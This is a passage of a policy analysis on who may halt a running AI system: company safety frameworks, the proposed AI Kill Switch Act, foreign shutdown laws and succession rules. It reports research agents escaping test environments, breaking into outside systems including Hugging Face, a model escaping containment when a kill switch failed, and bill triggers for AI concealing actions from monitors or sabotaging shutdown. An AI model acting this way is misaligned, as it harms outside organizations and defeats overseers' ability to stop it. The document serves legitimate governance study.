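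That conclusion is too broad, because METR's analysts were reconstructing a complicated story weeks later, while a live monitor only has to notice that something is wrong. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. The finding is more relevant to what happens after the alarm, when a responder with 30 minutes cannot read millions of words either and will probably ask an AI system whether the alarm is false. An overly charitable summary could lead the responder to let a dangerous run continue. It is safer to let AI systems raise alarms freely but require a person to check the underlying evidence before dismissing a severe one.

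### What members of Congress objected to

On August 10, 29 members of the House of Representatives sent OpenAI a letter with 23 questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They requested the logs and asked when OpenAI could have halted the incident, when it had fully stopped the agents, and which rules determined when staff had to tell the company's leaders.

OpenAI replied on August 31 but did not provide the logs. Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient and objected that OpenAI had allowed tests to continue after the alerts of June 27 and July 5. He also criticized the limits on the outside investigation, which covered only June 26 to July 13 and left out the first message boards and the later attack on OpenAI's own network.

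METR confirms that OpenAI set those dates and could remove non-public information from the published report. It also describes OpenAI as forthcoming, and says the company twice invited the investigators back and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. The investigators' account of what the agents did to Hugging Face is therefore fairly reliable, but it does not assess whether OpenAI's managers responded well, because that was outside the agreed scope.

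Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked when OpenAI had informed its board-level Safety and Security Committee. He also cited researchers who found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left nearly 20,000 messages on an abandoned German website. The researchers suggested that the company knew by June, which would mean it had another warning before the break-in.

His objection to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, matters most for the 30-minute rule. OpenAI had disclosed that the new model was "less monitorable" than its predecessor. The 30 minutes start only when a monitor raises an alarm, so a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor could keep running without anyone having to decide whether to stop it.

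### Toward automatic shutdown

OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that the company said its engineers were building these procedures, though people were still making the decisions. People were still making them in late October, when OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described four automated layers of monitoring followed by a human response.

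A limited form of automatic stopping already exists for some customers' agents. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, says that a monitoring system can block a conversation when an agent appears to be misreading its instructions. The check runs alongside the agent's work, so the agent may complete a harmful action before the block takes effect. The system can also flag legitimate work, and developers have no general way to resume a blocked conversation. A notice that the system has registered a block does not confirm that the agent has stopped.

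Automatic shutdown would solve the problem of nobody answering a page, but only if it works. On September 20, another internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment, and OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. An automatic system therefore needs a second, independent way to stop the agents, and someone on duty with the authority to use it.

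## What AI companies' own plans say about who decides

In their main public plans for dangerous models, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI identifies an on-duty employee who may order a halt to a running model. These plans, called safety frameworks, set out which dangers a company tests for, which safeguards it will add as its models improve, and who approves a release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one.

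Companies wrote their frameworks mainly to decide whether to release a model. An approval procedure that is safe before a release can be dangerous afterwards. When nobody can reach the chief executive, an unreleased model waits and no harm follows, but a released model that is doing damage keeps running.

Outside reviewers have found the companies' safety frameworks vague about who decides. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, finds that the updated frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack "clear decision authority". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies and concluded that vague commitments make their decisions hard to predict. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median score.

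In September 2026, Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls AI companies' decisions, calls this the right rule for the machine but points out that it leaves open who controls the off switch and who decides to use it.

### Five questions for Anthropic and OpenAI

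The table compares the frameworks of the two companies involved in the June and July episodes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising it.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
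|---|---|---|
| Who decides to pause or withdraw a model? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" on deployment plans | "The CEO or a person designated by them"; the board may reverse the decision |
| Who advises? | In-house experts and other staff, and usually trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders |
| Is there a deputy? | Not stated | The chief executive may designate someone; no name or post given |
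| Is there a time limit or fast track? | Not stated for a stop | A fast track, without a deadline |
| Who decides on restart? | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer and the chief executive approve a report on the models' risks every three to six months. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk rivals already create.

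Requiring two executives to agree on a release is sensible, since a disagreement or an absence only delays it. Anthropic does not say whether either executive may withdraw a model alone. If both must agree, the company might be unable to stop a model when one of them cannot be reached.

OpenAI's rule is more useful in an emergency, because its chief executive can hand the decision to someone else. But the delegation is incomplete by FEMA's standards, because OpenAI does not state publicly when that person's authority begins or ends, or what its limits are. If a stranger phoned the cloud firm in the grid example and claimed to have been designated, the night engineer could not check the claim against any published document.

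OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group and may decide without it. Under the framework, the group has no power to "filibuster". When a severe risk develops quickly, the group can handle a report urgently while its chair works with the leadership on an immediate response. This process would be much stronger if it had a deadline, for example by letting the chair order a pause if the chief executive had not replied within twenty minutes.

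In the same 2025 revision, OpenAI made safety drills a lower priority. It preferred to keep attacking and testing its own safeguards, an approach it considered more durable. Such tests can show whether a filter works, but not whether an engineer on a night shift knows whom to call and what to do if the call fails.

### The decision to pause

In its first policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors or if all competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe. Otherwise, it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment". Anthropic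 (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

Anthropic's reason for the change is that if one careful company pauses, less careful ones set the pace of development. That is a serious argument against delaying research for months, but it has little force against switching off a malfunctioning model for a night, because no rival gains much from a few hours' lead. Anthropic could keep its discretion over long pauses and still let an employee on duty order a short one.

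### Halting a model that is already running

Perez surveyed forty laws, guidelines and other instruments for governing AI. He found that only seven had binding requirements to stop a system, and that none fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume. Both companies' frameworks have the same gaps.

The strictest rule in OpenAI's framework is to "halt further development" of any model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, that level includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached that level. OpenAI was rewriting the rule at the time it might first have applied, although the company had written in 2025 that it expected to update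 the framework before any model became that capable.

Halting development does not necessarily switch off copies already in use. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, comes closer to covering those copies. It provides for teams that investigate incidents and "take action to mitigate and contain" them. It also refers to an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which contains the procedures for judging an incident's severity and notifying the right teams. The public document does not identify anyone who may order a shutdown.

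OpenAI has since published more outside both frameworks, including the 30-minute rule in August. On November 9 it introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. Nine days later it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, on safeguards from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that post, describes two ways of stopping research models. Work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, and a separate mechanism halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

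By late 2026, OpenAI, a leading developer, had published a means of halting a running model, at least for research models. The mechanism takes 35 seconds, but someone entitled to use it must be found first. In June, officials reportedly needed 75 minutes just to reach Anthropic's chief executive.

Anthropic also needs to be able to halt tests quickly. After OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from another firm's test environment and gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic's May 2025 policy promised to develop "internal safety procedures for incident scenarios". The governance commitments in the July 2026 version do not include that promise. Anthropic may have moved the subject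 to a separate document, since it publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements.

Both companies probably have more detailed internal plans. Anthropic's staff took two models offline within hours of the June order, and OpenAI has on-call teams it can page at night. Companies have good reason to keep some details private, because an attacker who knows which employee can stop a model knows whom to impersonate or threaten. But a hospital or a foreign government cannot consent in advance to a procedure it has never seen. A company could show the full plan confidentially to the parties that share a system, and publish only the positions that hold authority and the time each has to respond.

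### What the law requires companies to publish

California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, these developers must publish a yearly framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines run up to $1 million per violation.

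New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that the act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice. Companies that sign it write a safety and security framework and publish a summary.

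OpenAI (2026) says it designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the Californian law and the European code. The document does not name a successor or schedule drills. Unless OpenAI has misread its obligations, a company can satisfy both sets of rules without telling the public who takes over from an absent chief executive or whether its staff have ever practiced a shutdown. The main duties reported for New York also concern publication and reporting. Reporting deadlines of 72 hours or 15 days help investigators, but they do not establish who may act in the first hours of an incident.

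California can also fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A company that promised to answer every severe alarm within ten minutes could be fined for taking eleven, but it would be much less likely to be fined if it had promised only an "appropriate" response. Lawmakers could remove this incentive by requiring every large developer to publish a response time.

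The European rules have one practical benefit for governments that share a system, which is that a European official can call a company within EU jurisdiction. OpenAI has made a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for its models in the EU, and the subsidiary's directors oversee the most serious risks there. OpenAI has not said in the framework whether those directors may order a pause or whether engineers in California would have to carry it out.

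METR (2025) has drafted an example framework with headings for defining responsibilities and for readiness to respond to serious incidents. A regulator could start from those headings and ask each company to add who has the authority to stop the system, who the two substitutes are, and when the last drill took place.

### OpenAI without a settled leader, November 2023

OpenAI's history shows why a list of substitutes may not be enough. On Friday, November 17, 2023, its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two interim chief executives followed within three days. By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned.

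OpenAI had no Preparedness Framework yet, so authority to stop a model would have come from ordinary company powers. The table shows who could have used them.

| Dates in November 2023 | Who could give a valid order as chief executive | Likely acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 | Altman until about midday, then Mira Murati, the chief technology officer | Good, since staff knew both |
| Saturday 18 and most of Sunday 19 | Murati | Fairly good, though talks about Altman's return had begun |
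| Late Sunday 19 to Tuesday 21 | Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch | Doubtful, since most staff rejected the board that had chosen him |
| Wednesday 22 to Tuesday 28 | Unclear: OpenAI had announced only an agreement "in principle" for Altman to return | Good for an order from Altman, whatever his formal position |
| Wednesday 29 | Altman, whose return the company confirmed that day | Good |

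Until late on November 21, when it agreed to make way for new directors, the board also had the legal power to order a stop. But its position was weakening. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who remained after the dismissal, signed the employees' letter on Monday.

For most of this period, somebody had a good legal claim to order a shutdown, but getting staff to accept the order would have been harder. If an engineer had seen a model attacking outside systems on Monday afternoon and Shear had told her to shut it down, she might have obeyed because she could see the danger. If the evidence had been uncertain, some of her colleagues could have seen the order as a move by the board against the company and delayed carrying it out. Others might have asked Altman, who held no position at OpenAI that day.

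Microsoft ran OpenAI's models in its data centers and sold access to them, so it could probably have halted many of the servers. But it was also offering jobs to Altman and his colleagues, so a shutdown that Monday would have looked like an attempt to profit from the dispute, even if Microsoft's engineers had a good technical reason.

OpenAI issued its first framework on December 18, less than a month after the agreement on Altman's return, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. ETV Bharat quotes the company as saying that the leadership would make decisions and the board could reverse them. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* describes this arrangement as a hierarchy with the board at the top. It settles who prevails when the board and the chief executive disagree about a model, but not what happens when the staff refuse to recognize the board or two people both claim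 to be chief executive.

The 2025 version has another weakness in such a dispute. The designated person's authority comes from the chief executive, and it is unclear whether that authority survives if the board dismisses the chief executive. A better arrangement would give the power to pause to a post, such as the safety officer on duty, and keep it in force until a new chief executive and the board both revoke it in writing. The engineer could then obey the duty officer without taking sides.

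### Any employee, or only the leaders

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who inside a company can stop the training or use of an AI system, rather than just recommend a stop or ask for a delay. They compare the power they want with two older practices. Before a rocket launch, the controllers at each station report in turn, and one "no-go" holds the launch. At Toyota, any worker may pull the "andon cord" to stop the production line, and nobody may punish the worker for it.

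The argument for giving every employee this power is that the people nearest the work see trouble first, and some of them are awake at any hour. A junior researcher who has to persuade an executive loses time and risks her career, and the executive has a reason to keep the release on schedule. Anthropic and OpenAI both let staff report breaches of their frameworks, and Anthropic promises to protect those who do from retaliation. Neither company promises the same protection in its framework to employees who halt a run.

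Giving more people permission to shut down a system helps only if someone wants to use it. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the test, so they probably would not have used such permission. Staff also need to know which warning signs justify a shutdown.

The argument for letting only leaders stop a model is that a mistaken stop can do harm. Perez notes that someone can press an escalator's stop button for no reason, and the sudden halt can injure riders. Stopping a model that hospitals use could do far more harm, and a junior engineer may not know which hospitals depend on it. Giving more people the power also gives attackers more accounts to steal and more employees to bribe.

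This argument is strong for a public service but weak for a research test, because wrongly pausing a test loses the company only some computing time and the test can resume in the morning. Any employee should be able to pause one. For a model that outsiders rely on, a few trained people on each shift could have the power to intervene, starting with limited steps such as cutting the model's access to the tool it is misusing. The decision to withdraw the whole service could remain with an executive, provided that the holder of a named post takes over when the executive does not answer.

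Toyota's cord is a compromise, because pulling it first summons a team leader, and the line stops only if the leader cannot resolve the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works similarly, but the agents can do much more in half an hour than can happen to a car on a production line.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish their answers. They say each answer must identify a person who owns the decision, give the date the arrangement began, include a number that others can measure, and describe a stop that the company has used or tested in front of independent observers. A company that has done neither should say so. OpenAI's 35 seconds is a measurable number, but after the kill switch failed in September, it would be much more convincing if an outside observer timed it.

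The paper requires a person's name rather than a title, whereas FEMA prefers to name a position. A company can do both if its plan gives a position the power to stop the model and its duty log records who holds that position each night. Investigators can then ask that person why they stopped the model or left it running.

The paper also examined fifty older safeguards, from referees to second signatures, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. The sample probably overrepresents successful rules, since rules that nobody followed are less likely to be remembered. Still, a company doesn't need its rivals' consent to publish who may stop its models and who may restart them.

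## Laws and bills that let a government stop an AI system

By late 2026 Congress had passed no law that expressly lets a federal official order a running AI system stopped, and in June the commerce secretary relied on export controls instead. The main proposal to fill this gap is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced in the US House on July 23 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The draft is dated July 13, when nobody yet knew whose agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in, so the bill does not appear to be a response to OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in on July 21.

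### The clauses of the AI Kill Switch Act

The bill would apply to companies that sell access to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, thinks this covers the developers and the first firms to build products on their models, but not ordinary business customers. In the grid example, a large developer would probably be covered and the grid operators would not.

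These companies would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system or moving a service that depends on it to an older version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure.

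In an emergency, the Secretary could order a company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's cyber defense agency, and in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A "covered incident" must already have occurred, which means one of these:

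- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Sabotage or interference hinders a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

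Perez objects that this power covers completed incidents but not imminent harm. That is true of the triggers for deaths and damage, but the loss-of-control trigger is much broader. It includes a system that disobeys its operator in a setting related to critical infrastructure, so the grid model's unrequested switching commands could qualify before anyone lost power.

A company that receives an order must carry it out "as soon as practicable", notify users where it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site. The company must also preserve the model weights and its operating records. The bill gives no express power to destroy a model, and a Secretary who wanted one deleted would have to explain how deletion fits with the duty to preserve it.

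The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order if it files within 60 days.

Fines run up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company just above the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the system, so the higher fine would be more than fourteen times that. Fines are a strong deterrent, but the Secretary can impose them only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so they would not help when a system must be stopped immediately. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the government would still depend on the company to cooperate.

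The bill does not require companies to practice a shutdown or to keep someone on duty who can receive an order. It also excuses a "technical defect" that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown control failed during an emergency, as OpenAI's reportedly did in September, might escape a fine by repairing it in that time. Perez adds that the order has no time limit and that the bill sets no conditions for restarting the system.

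An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to halt training and shut down the model and every derivative under their control. They would also have had to state in advance when they would use that ability. According to Perez, no American proposal before Lieu's bill would have let a public authority intervene in an AI system that was already running.

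Lieu's bill went to the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, with Moran as its only cosponsor. The Next Web reported that the bill was still in committee in early September, and it had not become law when Perez finished his survey in October. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

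### The June and July episodes under the bill

The bill would probably not have authorized the June order against Anthropic, because none of the bill's triggers covers a risk of misuse that has not yet led to harm. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters, and the officials feared what people might do with the model, but nobody had died, no large loss had occurred and the model had not escaped anyone's control.

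It is debatable whether the bill covers the Hugging Face break-in. On August 6, Lieu cited such hacks as a reason to pass the bill that year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. OpenAI could also argue that the bill does not cover an unreleased research model, because the company neither offers it to outsiders nor earns revenue from it. Congress could settle both points by covering any system that acts outside its test environment, whether or not the company sells it.

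### When an official is missing

The bill does not name anyone besides the Secretary who may order a shutdown, so the system keeps running if nobody can reach the Secretary. Once the order has been given, the system stays off if nobody answers the company's appeal.

Other federal laws provide substitutes for the officials in the bill. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 generally governs who may temporarily fill a post that needs Senate confirmation. The Homeland Security Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence also have their own succession rules.

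| Official | Who normally steps in | When |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Homeland Security | The deputy secretary, then the under secretary for management, then others the Secretary has listed | Absence, disability or vacancy |
| Director of CISA | The deputy director, unless the president chooses another eligible official | Death, resignation or inability to do the job |
| Secretary of Commerce | The deputy secretary, with the same exception | Death, resignation or inability to do the job |
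| Director of National Intelligence | The principal deputy director | Absence, disability or vacancy |

These rules work well when an official resigns or is in the hospital, but they are much less clear about an official who is asleep. A CISA director who has missed three calls has not resigned, and a court might not agree that she was unable to do her job. The Homeland Security rule's term "absence" fits this case better, but the rule does not specify how long an absence must last or who may declare it.

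The Department of Homeland Security has already had one serious dispute over succession. It kept one list of successors for when a Secretary had left office and another for when a Secretary was unavailable during a disaster. Kirstjen Nielsen revised the order of succession before she resigned as Secretary in April 2019. In August 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that she had changed only the disaster list, so the next two acting secretaries held the post invalidly. The department disagreed, but several federal judges blocked or set aside policies the two men had issued. A company facing a fine of $20 million a day would have good reason to raise the same objection to a stand-in's order.

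CISA lacked settled leadership throughout the time Congress had the bill. Matishak and Smalley (2026), in *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain*, report that the agency had not had a Senate-confirmed director since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and that it had lost a third of its staff. One acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, moved to another job in the Department of Homeland Security in February 2026, according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). Nick Andersen replaced him. In November, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, after an earlier nominee withdrew. LoSapio's confirmation hearing was due on November 19, according to DiMolfetta's *Some in cyber industry have qualms about Trump’s latest CISA nominee* (2026).

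Markwayne Mullin also replaced Kristi Noem as head of the department during the year. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the June letter to Anthropic.

A valid acting director has the powers of the office, so Andersen could have handled an order. But the Vacancies Act limits acting service, usually to 210 days, with extensions linked to nominations. CyberScoop's *Nick Andersen*, a page that collects its coverage of him, mentions a deadline on his role. If an acting director's time runs out, only the Secretary may perform the duties that the law reserves for the director. An order would still be possible, but it would depend even more on reaching one person.

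The Secretary must consult two officials before issuing an order but does not need their agreement. The bill makes no exception for an official who cannot be reached, so a company could ask the court to annul an order issued without that consultation. Congress could let the Secretary act first and consult afterwards if either official has not answered within, say, fifteen minutes.

Being unable to reach the Secretary is a bigger problem, and the obvious remedy is to delegate the Secretary's power in advance. The Homeland Security Act generally allows the Secretary to delegate powers to other officers in the department. The Secretary could authorize CISA's senior duty officer in writing to order a pause of up to 24 hours if neither the Secretary nor the deputy answered. A court might object that the bill requires the Secretary to act through the director, so it would be safer for Congress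 to write the duty officer's power into the bill.

### Powers already in force in other countries

Perez counts seven binding instruments with stop provisions out of forty, but the sample makes such provisions look rarer than they are. Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and another twelve are international texts, technical standards and company commitments, most of which could not bind anyone. Seven is nearly half of the remaining fifteen national, regional and state measures.

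Four of those seven target a service or its use. One of the four, a Californian rule, makes a developer revoke a customer's license if the customer has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content. Only the laws of the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam provide for stopping a running AI system. None of the forty covers the servers a system runs on, the chips inside them or the power supply, although controlling these may be the only way left to stop the system when a developer does not answer.

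| Power | Who orders | Who carries it out | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | The same person | At once, if the stop function works |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Nobody; the duty is automatic | The organization using the system | No fixed limit |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | The model's developer | No fixed limit |
| South Korea, emergency shutdown | The head of any central government agency | The developer, provider or user | No fixed limit |
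| China, rules on AI services | Regulators | The service provider | After a refusal to correct, or in serious cases |
| Vietnam, AI law | State agencies, "when necessary" | The developer or provider | No fixed limit |

Article 14 of the EU act requires companies to build high-risk systems so that the person overseeing one can halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Under Article 26(5), an organization that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend its own use and notify the provider and the authorities. Neither duty applies yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

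The stop button is the European law's best provision for when nobody senior can be reached, because the person overseeing the system is already at work and can press it without calling a minister. But pressing it stops the system only where that person is using it, and no public authority may order anyone to press it.

The act can also make a company responsible for stopping a system that it cannot stop. A firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its legal provider and must correct, disable or withdraw it if it breaks the rules. If one of the grid operators heavily adapted the model, it could take on that duty while the original developer and the cloud firm still controlled the servers. The original developer would owe the operator technical help, but Perez notes that, under the act, this help is mainly for certifying the system.

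Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use this power since August 2, 2026. According to The Next Web, outsiders cannot tell whether it has, because its AI Office publishes nothing on the subject. The power belongs to the institution, so one official's absence does not remove it, but Article 93 does not specify who may use it overnight.

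South Korea's emergency shutdown is open to the most people. The head of any central agency may request one to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government without any institution to support it. His doubt is reasonable, since the riders at the subway station near Boston also all had permission to press the button. Still, if one minister cannot be reached, another can lawfully make the request, which the American bill does not provide for. The larger weakness is that the science minister may only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so a valid request could reach a company that cannot carry it out.

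China's government has included AI in its general emergency management system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a national plan from February 2025 that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The country's emergency response law divides the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. A standards committee's guidelines apply those phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. The severity levels could help a junior official decide quickly if each came with a named person and a permitted action.

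The binding Chinese powers are narrower. Under rules from 2023, regulators can suspend a generative AI service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or if the circumstances are serious. Rules in force since July 2026 cover AI services that imitate human interaction. If a provider discovers a major security threat, it must take measures such as limiting functions or stopping the service, without waiting for an order. The maximum fine under the 2026 rules is 200,000 yuan, or roughly $30,000, so a large company is probably more concerned about losing the service. Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparation for AI emergencies underdeveloped. Their proposals concern prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes.

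### When two governments disagree

None of these powers binds another state. A government can give orders to companies that have staff, property or customers within its reach, and it can cut connections at its own border. China's 2023 rules let the national internet regulator have other bodies take technical measures against AI services offered from abroad. Blocking a service protects people in China, but the system keeps running elsewhere.

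Suppose that in the grid example the first country orders the developer to halt the model, while the second wants it to continue because a sudden stop could black out its hospitals. If the servers in the second country need the developer's approval for every session, the first country's order ends the service in both countries. If the cloud firm has a complete copy of the weights and can run the model alone, the second country can let the firm keep running it, and the first can only disconnect its own grid. The outcome depends on who controls what the model needs to run, so the government with better evidence of danger may still lose.

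The American bill contains no exception for foreign users, so an order to shut down an American company's system could also end the service in Seoul or Berlin. The company would have to notify its users where practicable, but only the company could petition the Secretary or seek review in the appeals court. A foreign ministry that depended on the system could do little more than ask for an exemption, as Britain did in June. If the Commission instead withdrew the model from the European market, the developer could keep serving customers in the United States.

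In international law, a plea of necessity may sometimes excuse a state that breaks an obligation in an emergency, but it does not require engineers in another country to follow that state's orders.

Voluntary cooperation can work across borders. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus firms, internet service providers and the organizations that manage web addresses worked together to contain it. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". But the participants all wanted the worm stopped, whereas governments that share an AI system may disagree about whether to stop it.

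Perez found no legal instrument that requires the firms behind a shared system to help one another stop it. The EU act does require the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on technical access and assistance, so that the provider can comply. Two governments buying a system together could require a similar agreement on shutdown, and refuse to connect the system to their grids until every supplier had signed.

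## Succession and the two-person rule in US nuclear command

Since the early Cold War, American officials have planned for a president who dies, loses consciousness or cannot be reached during a nuclear attack. Rules of succession are meant to ensure that someone always has the authority to order a strike, and the two-person rule is meant to prevent anyone without that authority from launching one.

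### Who takes over, and how authority returns

The 25th Amendment, ratified in 1967, covers a president who is alive but unable to serve. Under its third section, the president can make the vice president acting president by sending a letter to the leaders of both houses of Congress, and can end the arrangement with a second letter.

Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment covers a president who cannot or will not sign a declaration of their own inability to serve. If the vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments declare the president unable to serve, the vice president takes over at once. If the president later writes that the inability has ended, those officials have four days to object. If they do, Congress generally has 21 days to decide, and the president returns unless two-thirds of each house support the objection.

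The Presidential Succession Act of 1947 applies only when neither a president nor a vice president is able to serve. Justia's *Vacancy in offices of both President and Vice President* (2024) reproduces the statute, under which the Speaker of the House comes next but must first resign from Congress. The president pro tempore of the Senate follows, and then members of the Cabinet, starting with the secretary of state.

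Neither text defines "inability", so lawyers could dispute whether it covers a healthy president whom nobody can reach. Federal departments do have specific rules for when their own leaders cannot be reached. FEMA distinguishes succession, delegation and devolution, each with its own trigger.

| Arrangement | What triggers it | Who acts | How authority returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th Amendment, section 3 | The president's letter | Vice president | The president's second letter |
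| 25th Amendment, section 4 | A declaration by the vice president and most department heads | Vice president | The president's letter, unless Congress upholds an objection |
| Succession Act | Neither president nor vice president can serve | The Speaker, then others in order | On recovery, if the cause was inability; otherwise the substitute normally serves out the term |
| Department's order of succession | The head leaves or is unavailable | The next position on the list | The head returns or a new one takes office |
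| Delegation of authority | Conditions written into the grant | The chosen official, for the listed powers only | Conditions written into the grant |
| Devolution | Leaders order it, or preset conditions arise while they are unavailable | Staff at another site | A handover procedure written in advance |

The last trigger in the table, which FEMA calls a "passive trigger", comes closest to solving the problem of absent decision-makers. When leaders are not available to activate the plan, staff act without permission once the preset conditions arise. A cloud firm could adopt the same rule by letting its team in another city take control of a shared AI system whenever the main security desk misses two scheduled check-ins.

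FEMA also requires each order of succession to list at least three positions and each department to train its possible successors every year. Departments must test their emergency call lists monthly and their alert procedures quarterly. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises anything as specific in its safety framework.

FEMA issued these rules in August 2024, and the policy governing them has since changed. The White House's *Executive Order on the Partial Revocation of Executive Order 13961* (2025) cites a new national continuity policy that President Biden issued on January 19, 2025. Two months later, in the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), President Trump ordered a review of that policy.

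### From the president to the launch crew

When American satellites detect a missile launch, officers at two military commands judge whether it threatens the United States. They bring more senior people into an emergency call until, if necessary, the president joins. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, cites estimates that the president would then have less than ten minutes to decide. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes what follows:

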